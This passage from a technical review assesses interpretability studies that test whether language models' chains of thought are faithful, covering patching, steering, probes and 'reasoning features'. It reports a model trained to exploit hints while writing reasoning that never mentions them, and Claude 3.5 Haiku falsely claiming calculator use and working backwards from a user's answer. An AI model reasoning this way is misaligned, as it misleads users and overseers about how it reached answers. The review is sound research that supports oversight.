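Researchers also disagree about whether transcoders are needed. Ameisen and colleagues found their transcoder features easier to interpret than neurons. But *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise" and builds attribution graphs directly from the neurons.

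### Activation patching and steering

To find out whether a model uses a feature, researchers have to change it. With a sparse autoencoder, activation patching can replace the values of a few chosen features with those from another run and leave the rest alone. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought Think?*, measure the effect as the change in the log-probability of the correct answer:

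Δ log P = log P_patched(answer) − log P_baseline(answer)

If patching raises the probability of 19 from 0.2 to 0.4, its log probability rises by log 2, or about 0.69. Suppose the patch also raises the probability of a wrong answer, 14, from 0.1 to 0.2. The model is then more likely to give either number, but 19 is still twice as likely as 14. Researchers can detect this by measuring the logit difference, which is the gap between the scores that the model converts into probabilities. It equals log P(19) − log P(14), which stays at about 0.69 in this example.

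The change in log-probability is also insensitive when the probability is already close to 1. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) points out that a rise from 99% to 99.9999% adds only 0.01 to the log-probability, although it requires a large change in the model's scores. The log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), rise by about 9.2. Plain probabilities can mislead too, because the same change in a token's score can raise its probability by very different amounts. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), adding 2 to the score can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. The choice of measure can affect the conclusions. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), the last token of a sentence's subject seemed more important for recalling a fact when the researchers measured probability than when they measured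 the logit difference.

Steering adds a feature's direction to the activations instead of copying values from another run. Galichin and colleagues use the formula

x′ = x + γ f_max d

where d is the feature's direction, f_max is the highest value it reached in a sample of text, and γ sets the strength. In the example with two numbers, let f_max be 5 and γ be 2. Steering with feature 3 then changes (3, 4) to (9, 12), which is three times as long. If the output changes, the direction can influence the model, but the model might never reach such a state on its own. Lindsey and colleagues had to use six times the normal feature values to make Claude 3.5 Haiku give synonyms instead of antonyms.

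Patching can mislead in a similar way. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes an "interpretability illusion" in which patching part of the activations changes the output, but not necessarily through the feature the researchers meant to change.

### Random features and unrelated runs

Many changes to the activations will affect the output somewhat, so a positive Δ log P means little without a comparison. One control is to patch the same number of randomly chosen features. If patching these raises the probability of 19 just as much, the features the researcher selected have no special role. The random features should be active and change by similar amounts, because most features in the dictionary are zero at any given position, and replacing a zero with a zero does nothing.

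Hanna and Ameisen used such a control in models of the Qwen3 family. Setting random active features to zero occasionally harmed performance. Multiplying the features they had selected improved performance, but multiplying random ones did not. Random features can also outperform the selected ones, as they often did in the larger model that Chen and colleagues tested.

Even a successful comparison with random features doesn't rule out that the effect comes from general information that activations from any worked solution may carry, such as that a number should come next. A researcher can test this by patching in activations from an unrelated run, such as a problem about train tickets whose answer is 31. If this raises the probability of 19 as much as the original patch did, the original patch was not supplying the result of the pencil problem.

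The same kind of comparison is useful without patching. Lindsey and colleagues took a paragraph and its translation, and divided the number of features active in both by the number active in either. They compared this with the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages, because some features are active in almost any text.

### What a test of reasoning would have to find

In the pencil problem, a feature for 24 that is active before the model writes 24 would be good evidence of reasoning. After the model writes the number, the feature could just be responding to the token. Hanna and Ameisen looked for early features with prompts such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the model must choose between "is" and "are" before it writes the number. They found features for the coming number before the model chose the verb, more often when the number was between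 1 and 3. In a similar task, the model had to write "an" before "accountant". Setting the "accountant" features to zero made "an" less likely where the model had been right, and multiplying them by five made it more likely where the model had been wrong.

The feature should also be active when the question contains "four boxes with six pencils each" and inactive when it contains "4 boxes with 6 pencils in total". A feature that responds to the words "boxes" and "pencils" would fail this test, because both phrases contain them.

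Finally, replacing the feature for 24 with one for 30 should change the answer to 25 specifically, since any disruption could stop the model from answering 19. Lindsey and colleagues ran this kind of test on a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they replaced the features for Texas with features for California, the model answered Sacramento instead of Austin. In the *Polymer* citation, replacing the feature for 6 + 9 with one for 9 + 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998. The graph for "(4 + 5) * 3" is closer to the pencil problem, because it contains features for the intermediate 9 even though the model writes only 27. But a graph alone does not show that changing the 9 would change the answer correctly.

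In a chain of thought, the result also depends on where the researcher makes the change. If the researcher changes the feature for 24 to 30 before the model writes the product, the model may write "30", and its answer of 25 could then come from the written number. To separate the feature's effect from the text's, the researcher can leave the written 24 in place and change only the feature. An answer of 25 would then mean that the model uses the internal quantity even when the text contradicts it. If the researcher changes the feature at the final answer, after the model has written "24 − 5 = 19", a model that repeats the subtraction from the altered feature would give 25, while a model that copies the written result would give 19.

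A failed search for a feature is harder to interpret than a successful one. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned rhyme in only about half of the poems they examined. For the rest, they could not tell whether the model had not planned a rhyme or the transcoder had missed the features.

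## What feature-level studies of chains of thought have found

Chen and colleagues, at Leiden University, describe their work as the first to test whether chains of thought are faithful by changing individual features. They used two open models from the research group EleutherAI, Pythia-70M (70 million parameters) and Pythia-2.8B (2.8 billion). They ran each GSM8K problem with two prompts, one containing only the question and the other adding three fixed examples with step-by-step solutions before it. They then patched feature values from the run with examples into the run without them and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct answer.

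In Pythia-2.8B, patching two features raised the log-probability of the correct answer by more than 2.5 with one dictionary and by more than 3.2 with another twice the size. If these are natural logarithms, the correct answer became at least 12 times as likely with the smaller dictionary and at least 24 times as likely with the larger one. In Pythia-70M, the effect varied from large gains to large losses. With the smaller dictionary, the average fell by about 8 as the researchers patched more features.

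Chen and colleagues conclude that prompting with worked solutions makes reasoning more faithful, but only in sufficiently large models. They tested only two models, which is too few to establish a threshold. They described a "clear scale threshold" in their preprint, but only a contrast between two sizes in the published version.

### A patch before the first step

The researchers patched the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any chain of thought for the new problem. In the pencil example, the model would have read three solved problems and the question about Ana, but would not yet have written "4 × 6 = 24". The patch can therefore show how the examples change the model's starting state, but not whether the steps it then writes reflect how it gets its answer.

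The activations also came from layer 2, which Chen and colleagues chose because features in early layers are easier to interpret. Pythia-2.8B has 32 layers, so nearly all of its computation happens after layer 2, whereas layer 2 is a third of the way through the six-layer Pythia-70M. The two models therefore differ in the relative depth of the patch as well as in size.

At such an early point, the patched features may carry only general information, for example that the text is a set of school problems and that a number will follow. This could make any number more likely, right or wrong. Patching in features from a different problem with the same three examples would have tested this, but the study did not include this control.

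A twelvefold increase can also be tiny in absolute terms, for example from 0.01% to 0.12%. Chen and colleagues do not report how many problems either model solved. Pythia-2.8B has no instruction training and is weak at GSM8K. Wei and colleagues had found that worked examples did not help models this small.

### Two dictionaries and random features

Another problem is that the researchers trained one sparse autoencoder on activations from prompts with examples and another on activations from prompts without them. Separately trained autoencoders do not number their features in the same way, so feature 7 might respond to prices in one and to months in the other.

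In *Is Chain-of-Thought Faithfully Reasoning in Large Language Models?*, the master's thesis behind the paper, Chen (2025) explains that the swap replaces the value of each chosen feature in one run with the value of the same-numbered feature in the other. Neither the thesis nor the paper describes a step that matches features across the two dictionaries. If each run had its own autoencoder, the same number could refer to unrelated features, and the patch could have used a value for months as a value for prices. A single autoencoder for both runs would avoid this problem, but the descriptions don't make clear whether the runs shared one.

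The comparison with random features adds to the doubt. The main experiment patched the features whose values differed most between the two runs, but in Pythia-2.8B, patching randomly chosen features often raised the probability of the correct answer more. Chen and colleagues infer that the useful information is spread over many moderately active features, which are missed when features are ranked by the size of the difference.

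That explanation depends on which features could be chosen at random. The results section refers to features that the examples had activated, but the methods section describes a uniform draw from the whole dictionary, which for Pythia-2.8B has at least 10,240 features. If 100 of these were active, a random pair would include an active one about 2% of the time. The other draws would change nothing, so any gain would have to come from something else.

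One possible explanation for the gain is the autoencoder's reconstruction error. After a patch, the decoder rebuilds the whole activation, and the rebuilt version differs from the original even if no feature has changed. If the baseline run used the original activation, part of the gain could come from this difference. That would also fit the results in Pythia-2.8B, where the gain was largest with two features and then declined (from over 2.5 to about 1.8 with the smaller dictionary). Patching zero features would show how much of the gain comes from reconstruction alone.

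Chen and colleagues also report, in the appendix to their preprint, that patching two features from runs without examples into runs with them raised the log-probability by about 3 in Pythia-70M with the larger dictionary. This gain is as large as the main result, but it came from the smaller model and from patching in the opposite direction, where the reasoning account predicts no benefit. A gain of this size is therefore weak evidence that the patched features have anything to do with reasoning.

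Chen and colleagues also report that worked examples made the features of Pythia-2.8B easier to interpret. GPT-3.5 described each feature in words, and the researchers measured how well the description predicted where the feature was active. The average correlation for 50 features in each condition was 0.056 with examples and −0.013 without. The difference is statistically significant, but even with examples, most descriptions predicted almost nothing.

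The study shows that changing an early activation in Pythia-2.8B can make correct answers more likely, and that this effect does not depend on the features that differ most between the prompts. It does not show that those features represent steps of a solution. Chen acknowledges in the thesis that patching one token position cannot trace how the effect of each step reaches the answer.

### What fine-tuning changes inside a model

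Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning raises the same matching problem. A crosscoder avoids it by learning one dictionary for both models, in which each feature has a direction in each model. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models*, a NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper, applies this method to supervised fine-tuning on chains of thought, which improved reasoning but severely reduced general performance.

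The crosscoder showed that fine-tuning adapted features shared by both models to reasoning tasks and suppressed features that only the original model used. Blocking the training signal for the shared features eliminated the reasoning ability, but blocking it for the features unique to the original model left the ability intact, so the gain in reasoning did not depend on suppressing them. Steering the original model with the identified features improved its performance by 3.46%.

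The paper concludes that fine-tuning reuses abilities the original model already had. This fits Kabra and colleagues' finding that a fifth of their training traces worked as well as the full set. But in such an analysis, a feature counts as relevant to reasoning if it affects performance on reasoning tasks. A feature that leads the model to write out its steps could affect performance whether the model works through those steps or fills in a template.

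A model with a known fault provides a clearer test of the tools. In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar used reinforcement learning to train Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, to exploit hints in multiple-choice questions while writing plausible reasoning. The model answered 98% of questions correctly with hints and 38% without them, and its chains of thought never mentioned the hints. The researchers then checked whether the model's features showed what it was doing.

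Singhal and Kumar used transcoders that others had trained on the original model. These transcoders had learned to approximate the original model's normal computation, so where they failed to reconstruct the new model's activations, training had probably added something. The failures were concentrated in layers 20 to 23. Two features were also active on every prompt tested in the new model and on none in the original. Singhal and Kumar call these features candidate parts of a circuit that hides the hint.

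However, the transcoders could not distinguish reading a hint from harmless changes in format. About a tenth of the total change in the signal was specific to hints. The pattern of reconstruction errors was almost the same for correct and incorrect hints, with a correlation of 0.971, and Singhal and Kumar take this as proof that the model conceals hints regardless of their content. But the two patterns would be almost the same anyway if most of the change has nothing to do with hints.

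An auditor who did not know about the hints would have learned from these features that training had changed the model, and roughly in which layers, but not that the model was using hints. The drop from 98% to 38% when the hints were removed from the questions is much clearer evidence of hint use, and measuring it requires no access to the model's activations.

### Deleting the features that two runs share

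Wang, Wang and colleagues (*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, 2026) avoided several weaknesses of the Leiden experiment. They had each model answer each question twice, once directly and once after writing a chain of thought. They used one autoencoder to encode the activations at the answer position in both runs, so each feature had the same meaning in both. They then removed features to see whether the answer became less likely, rather than adding features to see whether it became more likely.

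Let r be the activation in the direct run, aᵢ the value of feature i, and dᵢ the direction of that feature. The researchers subtract every feature that is active in both runs and measure how much the probability of the model's answer falls:

r′ = r − Σ aᵢ dᵢ

Δp = P(answer | r) − P(answer | r′)

If removing the shared features lowers the probability of 19 from 0.9 to 0.3, Δp is 0.6. Wang and colleagues treat a high Δp as evidence that the chain is faithful, because the direct answer depends on features that are also active after the chain.

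The researchers tested five models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, on GSM8K and three sets of multiple-choice questions. Removing the shared features had a large effect. As a control, which a simple comparison of patched and unpatched runs lacked, they removed the same number of features active in only one of the runs. This had almost no effect, even when they matched the size of the change.

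Overlap between the two runs predicted the effect poorly. Examples with above-median overlap had an above-median Δp 54% of the time, against the 50% expected by chance. Two runs can thus share many features without the answer depending on them.

The effect also varied by layer. On the LogiQA logic questions, it peaked at layer 24 of 28 in Qwen3-1.7B and at layer 31 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B. In Llama-3.1-8B, Δp differed by as much as 0.3 between neighboring layers. Studying a single layer can therefore be misleading, which is another reason for caution about results from layer 2.

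Some features that affected the answer matched nothing in the chain of thought. On a LogiQA question about the decline of Chinese folk art, Gemma-2-9B gave the same correct answer in both runs. The features shared at layer 11 included one for Chinese names in the Latin alphabet, and those at layer 21 included one for exam-style text and translations from Chinese to English. The chain discussed the crisis in folk art but not translation. However, the labels suggest that these features represent the topic and type of text, not a step in the argument.

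Δp may not measure faithfulness. A model might reach the answer 19 before writing anything and then write a chain to justify it. The features that produced 19 would be active in both runs, so Δp would be high. Wang and colleagues report checks against features that only identify the answer or are active almost everywhere, but a post-hoc chain could also share other features with the direct run, such as those for the topic.

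The study also includes only questions on which the model gave the same answer with and without a chain. The researchers did this to keep gains in accuracy from distorting the comparison, but it excludes problems that the model can solve only by writing out steps. The chain is most likely to contribute to the answer on those problems, so the features behind the answer might differ between the two runs. The experiment shows that the direct answer and the answer after a chain depend on many of the same features, but not that the written steps produced either answer.

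### Text written after the answer is settled

If a model settles on its answer early, the text that follows cannot be how it reached that answer. Boppana and colleagues looked for such cases in *Reasoning Theater* (2026) by training probes to predict the model's eventual answer from its activations at different points in the chain. On a question about the meaning of "New World Order", the probe showed the model was very confident of its answer from the first step, although the model wrote that it needed to "recall the term". They call this performative reasoning and contrast it with cases they consider genuine.

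The probes were accurate enough to save computation. On MMLU, the set of exam questions, Boppana and colleagues stopped the chain once the probe's confidence in one option passed a threshold and took that option as the answer. The probe's confidence was well calibrated, meaning that, for instance, about 90% of the answers it rated at 90% were correct.

*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) locates the step at which a model commits to its final answer. The researchers first cut the chain after each step and sampled an answer, to find when the answer stopped changing. This takes many runs of the model for each chain. They then trained a probe to sort steps by whether the model had no guess yet, a provisional guess or its final one. Stopping when the probe detected the final guess worked better than cutting every chain at a fixed percentage of its length, including on kinds of question that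 the probe was not trained on.

Finding 19 with a probe at the start of the pencil chain does not show how the model got it. If the model multiplied and subtracted within its layers, the steps it then writes describe that computation accurately. Later text can also change an answer that seemed settled, for example if the model finds a mistake while checking. These studies are therefore good evidence that some text comes too late to have produced the answer, but that text may still describe accurately how the model reached it.

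Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, approach the same question by damaging steps. They corrupt one step of a chain, cut everything after it, and look at the margin, which is the gap between the model's score for the correct answer and its score for the best wrong one. If the margin is M with the full chain and M′ with the damaged one, their measure is

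NLDD = 100 × (M − M′) / |M|

NLDD stands for Normalized Logit Difference Decay. A fall in the margin from 4 to 1 gives 75, and a rise from 4 to 6 gives −50. (The paper also divides both margins by a constant for each model to make models comparable, but the constant cancels out of this formula.)

Ye and colleagues used 100 problems from each of three tasks: tracking nested brackets, logical deduction with invented words (PrOntoQA), and GSM8K. The table gives the average NLDD and, in parentheses, the step at which damage had the greatest effect:

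| Model | Brackets (12 steps) | PrOntoQA (16 steps) | GSM8K (8 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.0 (step 11) | 20.6 (step 16) | 96.7 (step 6) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 9.5 (step 11) | 84.3 (step 16) | 96.1 (step 5) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 12.5 (step 9) | −52.5 (step 11) | 61.5 (step 6) |

They call the step with the greatest effect the reasoning horizon, and conclude that it usually lies 70 to 85% of the way through a chain, with later steps contributing little. In their table, however, its position ranges from 63% to 100%, and for two of the models on PrOntoQA it was the last step.

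Copying could also produce a late peak. A typical corrupted step in GSM8K is "She has 15 × 2 = 32 eggs". The researchers cut the rest of the chain, so that 32 is the last number in the text, and Liu and Garcia's experiments showed that small models readily repeat such a number. Cutting the chain also removes information, and in Liu's experiments that alone lowered accuracy sharply. Ye and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, which is that a low score at one step may only mean that the earlier steps were already enough.

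Gemma's result on PrOntoQA is the most striking, because the model answered 99% of these problems correctly and became more confident when a step was wrong. Ye and colleagues infer that Gemma had computed the answer in advance and that the chain only distracted it. But many corruptions in this task turn a statement such as "Every wumpus is a zumpus" into "No wumpus is a zumpus". When the correct answer is "False", a negative statement just before the answer might make "False" more likely whether or not Gemma had already computed the answer. Reporting the true and false problems separately would help decide between these explanations.

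The paper also reports that Gemma represented the bracket task correctly but could not use the representation. A probe recovered the bracket depth from Gemma's activations with 82% accuracy, although Gemma solved none of the problems when it wrote a full chain. However, each step in these chains ends by stating the depth, as in "stack depth is 2", and the probe read the activations at the end of the step. It may have detected the number in the text rather than anything Gemma had worked out.

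### Detecting unfaithful chains from activations

Instead of intervening on a model, researchers can train a classifier to recognize unfaithful chains. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, do this with a method called VERITAS, which translates activations into words. It relies on the Jacobian lens, a technique for estimating which words an activation in a middle layer makes the model more likely to produce:

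word probabilities = softmax(W · norm(J h))

Here h is the activation, and J is a matrix that describes how a small change at that layer affects the final layer, on average over ordinary text. The model normally uses the matrix W to turn its final activations into token scores, norm rescales the result, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities.

The researchers divided each chain into five equal parts. For every layer and part, they compared the activations for faithful and unfaithful chains about the same question, and picked the words that best matched the difference. Words associated with faithful chains included "text", "provided", "statement" and "assess". A simple classifier then labelled new chains as faithful or unfaithful, using the strength of the chosen words and how it changed from one layer or part to the next.

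The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on faithful and unfaithful chains, so guessing gives 50%. The judge is a language model with 7 billion parameters that is given only the text. The plain probe uses the activation at the last token of the chain.

| Chains | Judge | Plain probe, Qwen3-4B | VERITAS, Qwen3-4B | VERITAS, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BonaFide (planted hints) | 58.1 | 81.9 | 85.2 | 88.4 |
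| AQuA (algebra) | 67.3 | 73.0 | 76.5 | 72.0 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 60.6 | 56.1 | 71.9 | 68.8 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 57.1 | 55.9 | 76.8 | 77.3 |
| HLE-Bio (biomedicine) | 44.4 | 51.7 | 64.1 | 62.1 |

VERITAS did better than the other two methods on every set, although 64.1% on the hardest questions is still not far above guessing. Among the last four sets, a classifier trained on one kept 88 to 90% of its accuracy on the others without retraining, so it had learned more than the vocabulary of one topic.

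But most of these chains came from other models. Ten models wrote the BonaFide chains, and GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash were among those that wrote the other sets. Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B only read the finished text while the researchers recorded their activations. When Qwen3-4B reads a chain by GPT-4o-mini, its activations contain no record of how GPT-4o-mini reached the answer. For those chains, VERITAS detects something in the text that affects the model reading it, not a mismatch between the text and the computation that produced it.

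The labels depend on the text as well. Every chain in BonaFide follows a misleading hint, and a chain counts as faithful if it acknowledges relying on the hint. Features for words such as "provided" and "statement" may be active just because the chain mentions what the prompt provided. On the other sets, human annotators decided which chains were faithful. The judge did worse with the same text, but it was a small model with no training for the task, whereas VERITAS learned from labelled examples. A text classifier trained on the same examples would have been a fairer comparison.

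### One kind of step with three origins

In the same study of Claude 3.5 Haiku that found the parallel paths for addition, Lindsey and colleagues examined the model while it wrote its own chain of thought. They gave it three similar problems and drew an attribution graph for the step where it had to write an intermediate number.

In the first problem, the model had to multiply 5 by the square root of 0.64 and round down. The graph showed it finding the square root of 64 and using that to write 0.8. This step was faithful because the model did the calculation written in its chain of thought.

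The second problem replaced the square root with the cosine of 23,423, which the model could not easily compute. It gave a value and wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none. The graph showed no sign of a calculation, so the model appears to have guessed. Lindsey and colleagues caution that their method could have missed some of the computation.

In the third problem, the user asked for the same cosine calculation but added that they had worked it out by hand and got 4. This time the graph traced the model's value for the cosine back to the user's 4 and the coming multiplication by 5. The model had worked backwards from the suggested answer to 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5. In the pencil problem, the equivalent would be a model that sees 19 in a note, adds 5, and presents 24 as the product of 4 and 6.

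All three chains contain a similar line, in which the model states a value and then multiplies it by 5. A reader could not tell from that line whether the model had calculated the value, guessed it or chosen it to fit. These cases come closer to testing faithfulness directly than a change in log-probability does, because each graph traces where the model's number came from. But they are three selected examples from one model, and an attribution graph describes a simplified replacement for that model. They show that each process can occur but not how often it does.

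## Whether "reasoning features" respond to reasoning or to words

An attribution graph can show where one number in one chain of thought came from. Several groups have looked more broadly for features that are active whenever a model reasons, whatever the problem. Researchers could use such features to detect reasoning from the activations alone, and perhaps to strengthen it. But chains of thought also have distinctive words, such as "wait" and "alternatively", so a feature that is active in them may represent the reasoning or only the words.

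### ReasonScore

Galichin and colleagues started from the words. They compared DeepSeek-R1's chains with formal solutions to the same problems and looked for words that the model used much more often. After removing words that are common in books and choosing by hand from the rest, they had ten words of the same kind as "maybe" and "wait". Their measure, ReasonScore, ranks features by how much of their activity falls near these words:

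ReasonScoreᵢ = pᵢ Hᵢ^0.7 − qᵢ

Here pᵢ is feature i's share of all feature activity near the ten words, from two tokens before each word to three tokens after it, and qᵢ is its share everywhere else. Hᵢ is 1 if the feature is equally active near all ten words and 0 if it is active near only one. Suppose a feature accounts for 0.4% of the activity near the words and 0.1% elsewhere. Its score is 0.3% if it is equally active near all ten words, but drops to about 0.07% if it is active near only two, because Hᵢ is then 0.30.

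The researchers applied this to layer 19 of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's chains. They read the texts on which the 200 highest-scoring features were active, and kept 46 features that matched uncertainty, exploration or reflection. They then amplified individual features while the model solved problems. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the average length of the chain in thousands of tokens in parentheses:

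| Feature amplified | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3 (12.4) | 93.2 (3.9) | 50.0 (7.9) |
| 61104 (uncertainty) | 66.7 (12.0) | 95.0 (3.6) | 53.0 (7.5) |
| 4395 (reflection) | 56.7 (14.7) | 95.4 (4.1) | 52.0 (8.5) |
| 16778 | 56.7 (14.1) | 94.0 (4.7) | 51.0 (9.0) |
| 3942 | 56.7 (11.1) | 93.0 (3.4) | 46.5 (6.7) |

Galichin and colleagues report figures for seven features. Amplifying five of them, including 4395 and 16778, made the chains longer and the answers slightly better on all three tests. Feature 61104 improved accuracy with slightly shorter chains, while 3942 shortened the chains but lowered accuracy on two of the tests. The largest gain, from 16 correct answers to 20 on AIME 2024, is less impressive than it looks because the test has only 30 problems. The researchers had also chosen most of the features in this experiment because they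 raised accuracy on MATH-500. Of the 46 features, only nine had done so by at least half a percentage point. The researchers compared steering only with no steering, so the results don't show whether amplifying other active features would have helped as much.

Even a real gain in accuracy could come from the words a feature promotes. If a feature makes the model write "wait" more often, the model then continues from "wait", which in its training data usually comes before a check. That check may correct a mistake even if the feature represents only the word.

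Galichin and colleagues also asked whether the features exist before reasoning training. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the base model, Llama-3.1-8B, and then continued training the autoencoder on other combinations of model and text. They counted a feature as present if the resulting autoencoder contained a direction whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7 (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle).

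| Model | Text | Share of the 46 features present |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Ordinary | 0% |
| Reasoning | Ordinary | 0% |
| Base | Chains of thought | 4% |
| Reasoning | Chains of thought | 51–60% |

The best evidence in the positive case is that the features appeared almost only in the reasoning model, even though the base model processed the same chains. The features therefore don't simply reflect which words are present. However, reasoning training also teaches a model when to write "wait", and a feature that prepares the model to write it would appear at the same stage. The researchers also acknowledge that the base model may represent the same things in slightly different directions.

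### Features tied to formatting

*Thinking vs. NoThinking* suggests that the features most active during a chain of thought have more than one function. The researchers identified the features with the most total activity in the chains of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. One of them, feature 4416, was strongly active both on phrases such as "let's see" and "isn't working" and in the middle of calculations. The researchers suppressed the three most active features, one at a time, while the model wrote its chain.

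Suppressing feature 28634 made the model's output 454% longer, suppressing 4416 made it 410% longer, and suppressing 8893 made it 107% longer. The text became repetitive and contained much less mathematical notation. The model put a final answer in the required box in 10% of cases with feature 4416 suppressed, and never with either of the other two suppressed. The researchers conclude that the same features support both reasoning and formatting.

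Alternatively, the intervention may have broken the model. The autoencoder describes each activation with about 20 features, so suppressing the strongest one removes a large part of the activation, and a model stuck in a loop will not reach the box. Suppressing equally active features with no apparent connection to reasoning would help decide between these explanations.

The study also measured reflection by counting 16 words and phrases such as "wait" and "hmm". Suppressing feature 4416 reduced their count by about 19 per 1,000 tokens, which shows that the feature affects how the model talks about its work. The feature's strength was nearly the same on easy problems (75.2) and olympiad problems (73.9). The researchers take this as a sign of a stable reasoning pathway, but a feature for chain-of-thought style would do the same.

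### What would count as a reasoning feature

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) set three criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. It should be reliably active on text that involves reasoning and much less active on other text. A stock phrase such as "therefore" should not be enough to activate it on other text. And it should stay active when the reasoning is paraphrased without changing its logic.

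By these criteria, a reasoning feature that is active on "Wait, 24 − 5 is 19, not 18" should also be active on "The subtraction gives 19, so 18 was a mistake", but not on "Wait by the door until Ana has packed the pencils."

The main experiments used Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. For the last of these, Ma and colleagues used the same layer and the same dictionary as Galichin and colleagues. They took reasoning passages from two collections of worked answers, one on difficult mathematics (s1K) and one on general questions, and ordinary passages from the Pile, a large collection of mostly web text. Each passage was 64 tokens long. For every feature they recorded the highest activation in each passage and calculated Cohen's d, a standard measure of the difference between two groups:

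d = (mean on reasoning passages − mean on ordinary passages) / pooled standard deviation

If a feature averages 3 on reasoning passages and 1 on ordinary ones, with a standard deviation of 2, then d is 1. Ma and colleagues took the 100 features with the highest d as candidates for each model, layer and collection. This is a common way of finding reasoning features, and Chen and colleagues also chose their Pythia features by contrasting two kinds of run. Because Ma and colleagues selected candidates by d, they did not specifically test the 46 features from the ReasonScore study.

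### A few tokens in ordinary text

For each candidate, the researchers found the tokens on which it was most active and inserted a few of them into ordinary passages, typically three tokens in a passage of 64. They tried eight ways of doing this, such as putting the tokens at the start or replacing random words, and counted the strongest effect. Adding up their results for the 14 main combinations of model, layer and collection gives 1,400 candidates:

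| Effect of the inserted tokens | Cohen's d | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.8 or more | 44% |
| Medium | 0.5 to 0.8 | 12% |
| Small | 0.2 to 0.5 | 18% |
| Negligible | below 0.2, or not significant | 26% |

In individual combinations, 45% to 90% of the candidates became more active, counting small effects. With eight further configurations, which added three models and two other ways of ranking features, the range was 43% to 96%. The effect was weakest in Gemma-2-2B, where at most 2% of the candidates showed a large effect.

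Inserting tokens can clearly raise a feature's activation without bringing it to the level seen on reasoning passages. Ma and colleagues report that in layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B, the inserted tokens raised the median activation of candidate features from 26.2 to 68.5, compared with 144.2 on reasoning passages. For a typical candidate in that layer, the tokens therefore explain some of the usual activation, but less than half. Average activation came much closer to its level on reasoning passages, rising from 416.5 to 549.8 compared with 558.3, but a few features with very large values dominate that average. The share explained by tokens may be higher in other layers, since layer 22 had the fewest candidates that responded to them.

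The experiment is strong evidence that isolated words are enough to activate the features that showed large effects, so the activation of one of these features doesn't show that the model is reasoning.

### Counterexamples written by a language model

Some features might need a longer phrase or a particular style, which three loose tokens would not supply. Ma and colleagues therefore took 248 of the 364 candidates with negligible effects and had Google's Gemini 3 Pro look for counterexamples. Gemini read the passages on which a feature was most active and proposed a pattern that the feature detects. It then wrote ordinary text that contained the pattern and paraphrases of the reasoning passages that avoided it. An ordinary text counted if it activated the feature above half its highest level on the reasoning samples. A paraphrase counted if the feature stayed below 5% of that level. Gemini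 had up to ten rounds to find three of each.

None of the 248 features met the criteria, and neither did any of the 126 that the researchers examined in further configurations. Feature 1123 of Gemma-3-4B, for example, was active on a problem much like the one about Ana's pencils. Jane has 7 stickers and gives 4 away, and a first-person narrator says that the operation to perform is subtraction. Gemini's paraphrase kept the stickers and the subtraction but dropped the first-person statement, and the feature was inactive. The feature was strongly active, however, on an account of someone who "thoroughly labeled the cables" in a server room, so it apparently detects a way of narrating one's steps.

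Other counterexamples are less convincing. Feature 14872 was active on a text in which someone checks the recommended pressure for a car's tires and tries to work out which tire looks low. Gemini presented this as text without reasoning, but it describes a practical plan, which many people would call reasoning.

One of the paraphrases for the same feature also changed the argument. In the original passage, the model divides 17 candies between two children, gets 8.5, and then reconsiders because it can't hand out half a candy. The paraphrase omits this reconsideration and uses whole-number division from the start. If the feature represented the reconsideration, it should have been inactive on the paraphrase.

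Gemini wrote the explanations and counterexamples and also made the final classification, so it would help to have people check whether each paraphrase keeps the steps of the original. The procedure also searches for exceptions, and with ten rounds it may find some for almost any feature. Running it on features for something uncontroversial, such as French text, would show how hard the test is to pass. These doubts affect individual cases more than the overall pattern. Many of the examples are as clear as the one about stickers, and several features were active on "First, I need to" even when the next words were about coring an apple.

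*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* reports a small steering experiment in which Ma and colleagues amplified three top candidate features in Gemma-3-12B. One feature lowered accuracy on GPQA Diamond from 37.9% to 13.6%, and another lowered it to 20.2%, both below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. On AIME, accuracy was 26.7% without steering and 26.7%, 20.0% and 10.0% with the three features. Amplifying the features did not help, and some of them clearly disrupted the model, though the plain-language summary on the paper's ICML page describes the effect on benchmarks as small. These results don't contradict the gains that Galichin and colleagues found, since they worked with another model and had first screened 46 features for the ones that improved accuracy.

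### Why sparsity could favor words

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect this outcome. They represent an activation from a chain of thought as

h = a v + b g

Here v is a fixed direction for a recurring cue, such as the word "wait", and a is its strength. g stands for everything that varies between pieces of reasoning, such as the phrasing and the division into steps. It is random, spreads evenly over m dimensions at right angles to v, and has an average squared length of 1. The dictionary contains one feature for v and one for each of the m dimensions, so without a sparsity penalty it could describe h perfectly.

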